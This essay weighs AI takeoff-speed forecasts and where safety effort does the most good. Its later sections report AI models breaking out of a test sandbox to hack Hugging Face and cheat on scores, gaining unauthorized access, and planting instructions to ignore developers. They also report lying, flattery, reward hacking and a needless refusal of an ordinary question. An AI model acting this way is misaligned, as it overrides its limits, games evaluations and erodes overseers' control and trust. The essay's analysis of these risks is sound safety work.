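A forecast that requires takeoff to start soon and be fast gives a minimum for the chance of a fast takeoff. If superintelligence arrives within a year, takeoff from human level has to take less than a year, so Christiano's forecast implies at least a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff if nobody slows down. The remaining two-thirds includes fast takeoffs that start later. The AI Futures Project's numbers also give a minimum, because less than a year separates SAR and TED-AI if both arrive in 2027.

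The AI Futures Project changed its forecast substantially after one report from METR, whose findings it took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Simple extrapolations now put SAR between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the full model's median is February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure. The project published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors. Other researchers had also underestimated the speed-up. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

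Some well-placed people take an intelligence explosion seriously without giving a probability. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote a GovAI paper published on September 28. They warned that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that in one of their scenarios a year's worth of advances takes only weeks. They also said an explosion was far from certain, because of limited computing power, long training runs, diminishing returns and work that is hard to automate.

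### The case against a fast takeoff

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If "sustaining itself" means r = 1, Naam's estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, below Davidson and Houlden's range. Each new generation of AI would then contribute a smaller speed-up than the last, and progress would level off even with no humans involved.

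Naam argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's findings six weeks later made that hard to maintain. Naam's other arguments hold up better. Naam pointed to OpenAI data showing that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, and Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, notes that AI still cannot fully automate even the smaller tasks. Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accepted that progress had accelerated but found that each further unit of progress took more resources. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Davidson and Cotra agree that they are. The dispute is over whether the extra labor from better AI outweighs this difficulty, and Anthropic's data cannot settle it because the company's compute was also growing.

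Erdil doubts the loop for a similar reason. A software-only explosion requires AI to keep finding large improvements, over many factors of ten, with a fixed stock of chips and little new real-world data, until it makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give that more than a 10 to 20% chance in the next three years. METR measured a doubling, which is a small fraction of what an explosion would require. Erdil also expects full automation much later than the others, with a median of 2040, so some of the 80% or more he gives to no explosion before 2029 reflects when he expects takeoff to start rather than how fast he expects it to be.

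The need to run experiments could slow the loop even if ideas are plentiful. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by only 40%, which suggests that labor can make up for much of the lost computing power. But they were imagining a modest change to their own work, whereas full automation multiplies labor by hundreds while the number of chips stays the same. Davidson also suggests that some algorithms might show their advantages only in very large training runs. If so, a company with a fixed stock of chips could never discover those algorithms, however many AI researchers it had. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

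The need for physical work would mainly slow the last part of takeoff. AI could become superhuman at programming and mathematics long before it far exceeded humans in almost all areas, since those include laboratory work, manufacturing and other manual work. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. An intelligence explosion confined to software might eventually solve robotics, but someone would still have to build the robots and collect data from them.

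In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, also answered a critic who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like superhuman ability. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at most jobs, but argued that AI research is unusually easy for AI to learn because so much of it can be scored. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. AI has already gone from poor to excellent at competitive programming and well-defined mathematics, which can be scored in similar ways.

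Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is finding scores that a system cannot game. Patel replied that real breakthroughs improve many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for writing text and generating images. That is a good reason to think automated researchers could recognize a major advance, but it gives less assurance that they could judge the many smaller choices in between, where a higher score may mean only that the system has learned to do well on that test.

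Patel also argued against the view that AI progress depends on data only human experts can supply. With a student at Princeton, he compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In pre-training, the stage in which models learn from large amounts of text, better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering and from generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. If so, automated researchers could do it too, but they would still need computing power to find out which filters work.

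Patel forecasts that AI able to do this research will fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year. Those models are about six years apart, and companies greatly increased their computing power in between. By Davidson and Houlden's accounting, software alone would have to make twelve years' worth of progress to match this in one year. Their model makes a six-year jump like this somewhat less likely than not.

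### A range for each takeoff speed

The remaining question is how fast takeoff would be if it began within the next few years and nobody deliberately slowed it down. If getting from human level to far beyond it would take six years at the old rate of progress, a loop that strengthens as it runs could do it within a year. The model's figure of a little under 40% is a reasonable starting point for this case. METR's findings and the continuing growth in computing power are reasons to raise it, while limits on experiments, delays by human managers and the need for physical skills are reasons to lower it. A range of 25 to 55% seems defensible.

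Even if the loop does not strengthen, a slow takeoff is unlikely. In an earlier version of Davidson's post, full automation makes progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration. Six years of progress would then take two to three years, which is an intermediate takeoff. It would take more than five years only if the pace stayed below 1.2 times the old rate, which is less than METR's low figure for Anthropic today. A slow takeoff is more plausible if takeoff requires more progress than that. At two to three times the old rate, it would have to require more than 10 to 15 years of progress, perhaps because robots and laboratory science take that long to catch up.

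| Takeoff speed | Defensible range | Central guess | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (under a year) | 25–55% | 40% | Each improvement in software speeds up the next |
| Intermediate (one to five years) | 30–50% | 40% | Automation speeds up research, but compute or harder ideas limit the gain |
| Slow (over five years) | 10–30% | 20% | Physical work holds AI back, or the recent acceleration fades |

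These are judgments, and a few more months of data could change them a lot. Naam would put the chance of a fast takeoff below the range, and Kokotajlo would probably put it near the top or above. The chance should also be lower for a takeoff that starts around 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation. If partly automated research had gone on for more than a decade without an explosion, the feedback loop would probably be weak, although the larger stock of chips by then would raise the chance.

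In the earlier worked example, the chance of a fast takeoff was 30%, and an extra unit of work aimed at a fast takeoff was worth 1.7 times as much as one aimed at a slower one. With the other inputs unchanged, the ratio is 1.3 at a 25% chance, 2.7 at 40% and 4.9 at 55%.

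## What is the case for putting fast-takeoff worlds first?

Most people who put fast takeoff first argue, without a formula like Cotton-Barratt's, that most of the danger lies in fast-takeoff worlds, that few others will have time to help in them, and that preparations must be in place before takeoff starts. The claim about danger is the most intuitive, but it gives less guidance than it seems to.

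### Why speed adds danger

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by trial and error, and so do AI developers. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this method will fail for superintelligence. Many of the most important problems do not appear in systems too weak to do serious harm, so developers would have to solve them "on the first critical try, with little time to iterate".

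A critic commenting under *The Problem* explained why extra time might help. As AI improves, it may cross two thresholds, becoming motivated to act against people and becoming able to overpower them. If the motivation comes first, researchers can study it and test remedies in systems too weak to succeed. If the ability comes first, people will for a while have extremely capable AI that is not working against them and can help with safety research. Either way, the gap between the thresholds helps only if it lasts long enough to use, and a fast takeoff might shrink it to weeks.

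The weaker, trusted AI systems that many plans use as safeguards would also go out of date faster. Forethought suggests using them to supply training signals, monitor the stronger systems, protect critical infrastructure from attack, and contribute to safety research. If AI makes six years of progress in one year, a three-month-old trusted system is behind by what would have been a year and a half of progress at the old pace.

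A fast takeoff also makes it more likely that one company or country gains a decisive strategic advantage. The two Forethought contributors who estimated the value of the future also guessed at the chance of this, but by date of full automation rather than by takeoff speed. Both expected takeoff to be slower if automation came later. One put the chance that some country gets such an advantage at 90% if automation comes in 2027 and 60% if it comes in 2045. The other's figures for the US and China add up to 95% for 2027 and 85% for 2045. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to lead to many AI systems controlled by many different people, because developers would license out copies and competitors would have time to catch up. That would make the world less vulnerable to a single AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

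Finally, governments and courts may be too slow to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments and courts would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and the legal status of digital minds. This is a weaker reason to single out fast takeoff, because a slower takeoff that produced a century of progress in three or four years would also overwhelm most legislatures.

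However, Forethought notes that today's AI may be unusually safe, because it picks up a deep understanding of human values by learning from human writing. If takeoff comes soon, today's methods are more likely to produce it. This helps only if a fast takeoff grows out of current language models, and some of the people most worried about a fast takeoff expect it to come from a different kind of AI.

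### How much of the risk is in fast-takeoff worlds?

A scenario's share of the total risk depends on its probability and on how dangerous it is:

share of risk from fast takeoff = (probability of fast × risk if fast) / (probability of fast × risk if fast + probability of slower × risk if slower)

Suppose a fast takeoff has a 40% chance and a slower one 60%. One participant in the discussion of *The Problem* thought that three years with roughly human-level AI would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Suppose, then, that the risk of takeover is 45% in a fast takeoff and 15% in a slower one, figures chosen only to match that ratio. The fast case then contributes 18 percentage points of risk and the slower case 9, so the fast case accounts for two-thirds of the total risk despite being less likely. If the chance of a fast takeoff were 25%, the bottom of the range defended earlier, the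 fast case would still account for half.

The result depends on how much safer a slower takeoff is, and MIRI gives little support for a large difference. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. A defender of the essay compared the problem to raising a dragon that will one day be able to burn down the city. Lessons learned from the baby dragon have to work on the adult the first time, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. If the risk is about 90% at every speed, fast takeoff accounts for 40% of the danger only because it has a 40% chance of happening. The people who are most pessimistic about fast takeoff may therefore have the least reason to think that risk is concentrated there.

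The critic replied that the dragon analogy shows only that the two situations differ. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so one has to say which differences would make a safety method fail. The defender answered that many things change at once when AI becomes able to take over, and doubted that even two-thirds of the solutions developed on weaker systems would keep working. The critic seems right that time lowers the risk somewhat, since researchers can discover the failures that show up early. But nobody has measured how much it lowers the risk, and the factor of three is one person's judgment.

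### Slow takeoff may be deadly too

So far the calculation counts only takeovers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control of the future without any AI plotting against them or any sudden jump in AI ability.

One argument starts from the fact that economies and governments need people. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, and on soldiers and police who can refuse orders. If AI replaces people in these roles, companies and governments will have less incentive to look after them. Oil states are a partial precedent, because governments that rely on oil revenue can give their citizens less attention.

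Competition drives the process. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. The obvious remedies may only shift the problem elsewhere. For instance, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this, though they believe people can still intervene. They quote a 2024 estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually hands over control and goes extinct as a result.

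The table adds this danger to the earlier example, on the assumption that people gradually lose control in some fraction of the futures that avoid a takeover.

| Chance of gradual loss of control if there is no takeover | Total risk in a fast takeoff | Total risk in a slower takeoff | Share of all risk in fast-takeoff worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 15% | 67% |
| 20% at either speed | 56% | 32% | 54% |
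| 50% at either speed | 73% | 58% | 46% |
| 50% in a slower takeoff, none in a fast one | 45% | 58% | 34% |

The last row probably understates the danger of fast takeoff, because AI could also take all the jobs within a year. A fast takeoff might end the competition by putting one actor in charge, but ordinary people would then have even less influence. Still, adding the same danger at both speeds removes most of the concentration of risk in fast takeoff.

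The size of the added danger is unclear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Heavy dependence on AI alone does not qualify. A process that takes decades gives people many chances to reverse it before that point.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using new wealth to buy political influence, but not feedback that would slow the process, such as mass movements against AI. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people would not coordinate to stop the process and answer that AI could help states shape opinion and suppress unrest before it spreads. But their answer is more an explanation of why resistance might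 fail than evidence that it would. Jedlička's alternative is not very comforting either, since it includes major social conflict, possibly before advanced AI arrives.

Raemon, the LessWrong writer who objected to the term "slow takeoff", makes a more extreme argument in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*. Among other optimistic assumptions, the post grants that researchers run many informative experiments on near-human AI, the first superintelligent systems are somewhat kind, defenses work against early attempts to seize power, and Earth gets special protection. But it also assumes that nobody fully solves the problem of giving AI the right goals and that no single authority controls the world.

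The danger then comes from something like evolution, because digital minds can copy and modify themselves. If even one lineage tries to grab as many resources as it can, it will grow faster than the others, and its descendants will tend to do the same. This does little harm while there are unclaimed resources in the solar system, but those eventually run out. Ordinary humans then still hold valuable matter and energy, and are far too slow and weak to defend them. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years after such a takeoff, and considers 80 very unrealistic.

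Raemon accepts that the problem would be solved if the kind majority agreed to stop the grabby lineages, but they would have to do it early. If digital minds think hundreds or thousands of times as fast as people, a year's delay allows the equivalent of centuries of selection. Raemon admits to a lot of uncertainty. One commenter preferred to "muddle through", without claiming that this was likely to work, and compared today's planners to someone who sees an early steam engine in 1712 and tries to make the Industrial Revolution go well. Such a person could not have foreseen most of what followed, and an ambitious plan might have made things worse.

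The post's argument depends on several things going wrong in sequence, so "probably" seems too strong. But it does show that people could survive the takeoff and still not be safe. Raemon's remedy is to solve the deep technical problems early in takeoff, and research on those problems would also help in a fast takeoff. Preventing gradual disempowerment requires different work, on democratic institutions, taxation and measuring human influence, because it can happen even if each AI system obeys its developers.

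### High risk may be hard to reduce

Even if fast takeoff contains most of the danger, work on slower takeoffs may reduce risk more. In the earlier example, the risk of takeover was 45% in a fast takeoff and 15% in a slower one. Suppose one project would lower the first figure by 0.1 percentage points and another would lower the second by 0.2. Multiplying each reduction by the probability of that kind of takeoff gives 0.04 points for the fast-takeoff project and 0.12 for the slower-takeoff project. The second project is three times as valuable, although it addresses only a third of the danger.

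Nobody can remove more risk than there is. Forethought gives this as one reason to expect better opportunities on short timelines, where it thinks the risk is higher. This limit matters to a whole field hoping to eliminate a danger, but it hardly matters to one more project, because nobody expects a single research team to reduce the risk by 15 percentage points.

Risk would be a good guide to priorities if each extra unit of work removed the same fraction of it everywhere, since a 1% cut in a 45% risk is worth three times as much as a 1% cut in a 15% risk. But in Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty, extra work can add equally to the chance of success at very different levels of risk. Suppose that 25,000 researcher-years will go into the problem that illustrated the model, which needs between 100 and 100,000. The risk of failure is 20%. If the problem were ten times as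 hard, needing between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, the risk would be 53%, but one more researcher-year would still add about 0.0006 percentage points to the chance of success.

In that model, a problem can also be risky because little work will go into it, in which case extra work is worth more. But the scarcity argument already includes that benefit, so someone who favors fast takeoff both because it is neglected and because it is dangerous may be counting the same benefit twice.

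### Few people will have time to help

Cotton-Barratt and Ord made the scarcity argument in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (Future of Humanity Institute, August 12, 2014). They expected concern about AI to spread through society during a slow takeoff, perhaps until it matched or exceeded the support for work on climate change. The total amount of safety work might then reach "hundreds of times" what had come before. Researchers would also understand the threat better, which could make their work several times more valuable. A fast takeoff would leave no time for concern to spread or for understanding to improve.

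They therefore recommended aiming safety research at fast takeoff, even though they thought a slow one was much more desirable. If returns are logarithmic and a slow takeoff gets 100 times as much work in total, an extra unit of work aimed at fast takeoff is worth more than one aimed at slow takeoff unless the chance of a fast takeoff is below about 1%. At a 10% chance, it would be worth 11 times as much.

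The ratio is probably much smaller today. In 2014 the field had only a few dozen people, so almost any public interest would have multiplied it many times over. Much of the growth that Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected during takeoff has since happened before it, and work done before takeoff helps whether takeoff is fast or slow. When the AI pioneers warned of an intelligence explosion in September 2026, people still did most AI research. The earlier worked example used a ratio of 4 instead of 100, and AI labor could raise or lower it. It also matters whether people who join the field during a slow takeoff would work on the right problems.

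A reader of the 2014 post asked whether the argument depended on how hard the problem was. If success is very unlikely in a fast takeoff, extra work might do more good where the odds are better. The reply was that this calls for a modest adjustment, because nobody has robust evidence about the difficulty.

A calculation supports this. Suppose the best guess is that solving the problem takes 100,000 researcher-years, with about a two-in-three chance that this is right to within a factor of ten (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). An extra researcher-year is then worth 3.3 times as much in a fast takeoff with 25,000 researcher-years of work as in a slower one with 100,000. Purely logarithmic returns would make it worth 4 times as much. If the best guess is a million, the advantage falls to 1.8 times. With a best guess of 100,000, extra work is worth most when the total is only about 500 researcher-years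 and the chance of success is about 1%. Extra work can therefore be very valuable even when success is unlikely, as long as people are very unsure how hard the problem is. Whether they know enough about fast takeoff to call it nearly hopeless is a separate dispute.

Scarcity is the most direct of the three arguments for prioritizing fast-takeoff worlds, because it is about the value of extra work rather than the size of the danger. But it supports a particular piece of work only if that work would help there. A method that takes two years to test on near-human AI may be neglected in fast-takeoff worlds because nobody could use it in time.

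### Preparations that cannot wait

Someone who prepares for a fast takeoff can change plans if it turns out to be slow, but the opposite mistake cannot be corrected. This is a reason to do fast-takeoff work first, even if both kinds of work are equally valuable in the end. Slow-takeoff work also becomes more relevant if it is done later.

How much time safety researchers would have during takeoff depends on what kind of AI causes it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom and Doom 1* that superintelligence will come from a new approach, more like the human brain than today's language models. Once such a system does anything impressive that existing AI cannot, Byrnes expects it to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to become superintelligent. A company with 300 researchers could do 30 person-years of work in about five weeks, which is too little time for safety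 researchers to develop and test a new method.

Greenblatt objected in the comments that developers would probably build weaker versions of the new approach first and combine them with language models, which would smooth the transition. He added that the first versions might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to match top experts, and that closing this gap would take a while. He estimated that even in the board game Go, an unusually favorable case for AI, going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expected takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

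On Greenblatt's view, researchers could do a good deal during takeoff, but some preparations would still have to happen before it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples: agreements to share power after human-level AI arrives, and reforms to institutions that change slowly. A country that already has an overwhelming lead has little reason to agree to share power.

The weaker half of the argument is that work for slow takeoff can wait. In the 2021 forum discussion *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, Byrnes accepted that a hundred-year takeoff would be slow enough for that, but thought ten years might be enough only if AI alignment had a cheap, simple solution that someone found immediately and everyone could understand. Byrnes thought it much more likely that people would have to start thinking about the problem in advance.

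Some work takes years however many people do it. A research program in which each experiment depends on the last does not finish ten times as fast with ten times the staff. If it needs eleven years, a ten-year takeoff is too short, even with unlimited funding. New ideas also take time to win acceptance. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, but most geologists accepted it only in the 1960s. If a safe way of building AI requires companies to abandon their current methods, the evidence has to reach them before they have built everything on those methods.

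Political and educational work can take just as long, so people who want its benefits in ten years may have to begin now. Forethought gives as examples recruiting students, supporting junior politicians who may later hold senior posts, and building up AI safety research in China, though it was comparing timelines rather than takeoff speeds.

The estimates in the previous section further weaken the case for waiting. By those estimates, a slow takeoff is only half as likely as an intermediate one, and an intermediate takeoff lasting two years would leave little time to hire a team, learn how the new systems work and get a law passed. So in most futures without a fast takeoff, people would have some time to react but little to prepare.

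It makes sense to put fast-takeoff research ahead of work that can wait because it is quick to do and depends on details nobody knows yet, such as fixing the faults of a particular near-human system or writing rules for a product that doesn't exist. There is much less reason to put it ahead of a fifteen-year effort to build a research field, which would finish too late for a ten-year takeoff if it began when the takeoff did.

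## Does safety work achieve more when takeoff is gradual?

Extra work on a neglected problem is valuable only if it can succeed. Some people in AI safety think a fast takeoff is nearly hopeless, while a gradual one would give researchers and governments many chances to find and correct mistakes. If they are right, the field should focus its limited effort on gradual takeoffs, even though fast ones are more dangerous and more neglected.

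### Is a fast takeoff nearly hopeless?

The discussion under the forum post *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* calls futures "pretty doomed" if AI arrives soon, takeoff is fast, and alignment does not come by default, meaning that ordinary training does not happen to produce AI that does what people want. If any one of these conditions does not hold, cooperative plans that fail gracefully start to look better. The claim therefore does not cover every fast takeoff. A fast takeoff might go well without extra work if alignment does come by default, and one that started in 2045 would follow two more decades of research.

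MIRI is more pessimistic about every takeoff speed and expects extinction without an aggressive policy response. Yudkowsky expressed a similar view in an August 2026 debate with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, a new organization that works on aligning superintelligence. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). Irving signaled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, extra years of takeoff help little unless people use them to stop development, so his view gives no reason to shift technical research from fast takeoffs to gradual ones.

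Christiano comes closer to supporting such a move. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argued that an intelligence explosion would make alignment technically harder and failure rapidly more harmful. He thought the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can, which is an appalling risk but still leaves a substantial chance of avoiding it.

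In the earlier worked example, which gave a fast takeoff a 40% chance, extra work aimed at a fast takeoff was worth 2.7 times as much as work aimed at a slower one. If there is some chance that no realistic amount of work would change the outcome of a fast takeoff, the value of fast-takeoff work falls in proportion to that chance. The table gives the chance at which the two kinds of work become equally valuable, above which the field's priorities would change.

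| Chance of a fast takeoff | Value of fast-takeoff work relative to slower-takeoff work | Break-even chance that a fast takeoff is beyond help | The same, if half of slower takeoffs are also beyond help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 25% | 63% |
| 40% | 2.7 | 63% | 81% |
| 55% | 4.9 | 80% | 90% |

If the chance of a fast takeoff is 40%, the central guess, the hopelessness argument works only for someone who is nearly two-thirds sure that a fast takeoff is beyond help and also sure that slower ones are not. Few people hold both views that confidently. At the bottom of the range, a 25% chance that a fast takeoff is beyond help is enough, so the argument is strongest for people who already consider a fast takeoff unlikely.

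### What could still work in a fast takeoff

Researchers could finish some methods in advance. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) revisits a 2016 essay in which Christiano made the case for this. He thought that developers might reach human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that researchers could do meaningful work before they knew more about what powerful AI would look like. His view looks good a decade later, since language models trained with familiar methods do much of the work at AI companies.

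Irving wants to use theory to prepare for AI systems that do not exist yet. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he described building a mathematical model of a superintelligent AI and checking whether a given method of supervising it would work in that model. The main candidate methods are forms of scalable oversight, in which AI systems help to supervise AI that people can no longer check unaided. He said no method now in use has a proof that it keeps working at scale, even in a simplified setting.

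Researchers have already found one serious obstacle without any superintelligent AI. In experiments at OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people argue over the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. The team fixed one flaw in the rules after another until it got stuck. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the mistake, so the honest debater could only object that there was one somewhere. Irving thinks that AI debaters and other forms of scalable oversight could well run into the same problem, and nobody has a good solution. The work was still useful because it lets a company learn about the flaw before takeoff instead of during it.

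Developers could also commit in advance to slowing down. Irving thinks the training methods that keep AI safe may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. A company could use a method two to ten times slower during a pause of a few months, but not during a race. Christiano thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he told Patel, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going badly wrong.

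The record on such commitments is mixed. Anthropic had said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed, but Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that it then paused some training anyway. The company's willingness to stop is encouraging, though it is less encouraging that its own plan had not led it to expect a pause.

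The last hope is that AI systems will do the alignment research themselves. In November 2026, Christiano thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He expected better grading of AI's work and fixes for reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading) to help for the next few generations of models. For later models, according to Patel, the hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

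These odds apply to each approach separately, and developers can combine several. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working, and succeeded or failed independently, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. But they probably aren't independent, because most of them require people, or AI that people trust, to tell good work from bad. Developers would also have to know which approach had worked before they relied on it.

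AI labor has the same weakness. A company could set a million AI researchers to work on alignment in the middle of a fast takeoff and still not know whether to believe them. Irving proposes giving them theoretical problems first, because a computer can check a proof. That would help, but a proof shows only that a method works in a simplified model, and people have to judge how closely the model resembles the real system. Automated research will also drift toward whatever is easiest to score unless someone corrects for it. Yudkowsky has doubted that AI narrow enough to be safe could do alignment research better than people.

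### What extra time offers

A gradual takeoff lets developers take smaller steps. An AI slightly more capable than one they have tested for months is less likely to surprise them than one vastly more capable. But small risks add up. Ten steps that each carry a 2% chance of catastrophe carry a combined risk of about 18%, which is higher than the risk of a single leap with a 15% chance. The smaller steps are safer overall only if people use what they learn from each one to make the next less risky.

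Irving doubts that lessons from weaker systems will keep applying as systems get stronger, because he expects a "phase shift" around human level, where people can no longer judge what an AI has done. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained around 2022, mostly to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions politely but readily wrote horribly racist poems. Programs that play the board game Go fail in a related way. If one trains only against a fixed, weak opponent, it learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes and then loses badly to a strong player. An AI that is more capable than its human graders could similarly learn to please them instead of doing the job well.

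His interviewer suggested that more capable models would carry good behavior over to new situations more reliably. Irving thought that might be true, but one of Anthropic's Claude models had recently refused to answer an ordinary question about his rental contract, apparently because it suspected a cyberattack. Hubinger takes a similarly mixed view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Christiano also warned in his 2016 essay that building human-level AI would not necessarily teach anyone much about aligning it.

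Tests on weaker systems are still very useful, because a method that fails on a near-human system will probably not work on a superhuman one. Success is weaker evidence, since the method might fail later for a new reason. Extra time therefore helps researchers discard bad ideas more than it helps them confirm good ones.

Researchers in a gradual takeoff would also understand the problem better, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected, but the problem could keep changing as they worked. AI at the end of a ten-year takeoff might differ from AI at the start as much as language models differ from the hand-written programs that came before machine learning.

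Political work may also be obsolete by the time it matters, especially a law about today's products or an organization with one narrow task. AI that could do most office jobs might cause mass unemployment years before it became superhuman, and few current political plans would survive that unchanged. The earlier argument for starting slow projects now therefore applies most strongly to those that can change direction, such as training people to understand the issues and advise whatever institutions exist by then.

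Extra time probably helps most with using AI labor. Over several years, people could check AI systems' research against how things turned out and learn which kinds of work they could trust. But trust may grow faster than reliability. After a few years of excellent results, people may check an AI researcher's reports as rarely as they check a calculator's arithmetic, which is dangerous if some of the errors are deliberate.

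People may also get used to the risk. Every year without a catastrophe makes the warnings look more alarmist, while the economy comes to depend on AI and stopping gets more expensive. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worked out whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and others later checked whether CERN's particle collider could destroy the Earth. Each project had one obvious moment to ask the question, but a gradual takeoff has none, and each new model may look too much like the last one to need a full review. The answers in both cases were reassuring, so these precedents don't show whether either project would have stopped for a worrying one. A fast takeoff might also lack an obvious starting moment if it happened inside a company.

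Customers also don't reliably punish visible faults. Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* gives two examples from Mowshowitz, both OpenAI models. GPT-4o flattered its users absurdly, but a loud group of them still demands its return. The other, o3, often lied, but people valued its reasoning.

A gradual takeoff gives governments and other outsiders more time to notice a dangerous project and stop it, though this only helps if they are capable of acting. In a very fast takeoff, the outcome depends on the competence of whichever team gets there first. But a longer takeoff also means more projects, any one of which could make a fatal mistake, and a well-behaved AI built by one company will not necessarily stop another company from building a dangerous one.

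### Did developers learn from the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the models were trying to cheat on the test. They found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service they could use, reached the open internet through it, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and stole information that raised their scores. The incident was an almost ideal warning because it was serious and public but did limited direct damage.

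Anthropic had disclosed an earlier incident in April, in which its Mythos model gained unauthorized access. The company found out when a researcher received an email from the model. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that similar incidents had been happening internally for a while. OpenAI tried to patch each escape route, but it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

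Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, describe how OpenAI missed several chances to catch the July attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board and getting forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, another team followed up an automated security alert and found activity connected to the test and the message board.
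- On July 5, an outage on the message board triggered a security incident.
- On July 11, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI needed another week to work out what was happening.

The response was much stronger once the failure had reached another company. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which models learn from rewards) on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company shifted resources toward safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic then halted some reinforcement learning too, after its own agents took unauthorized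 actions on the internet from test environments.

In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in one of them, an unreleased model had written instructions to ignore developers' messages into summaries it would later read. The company now plans to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. These disclosures are voluntary. New state laws in California and New York require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so they would not have required OpenAI to reveal even the July attack.

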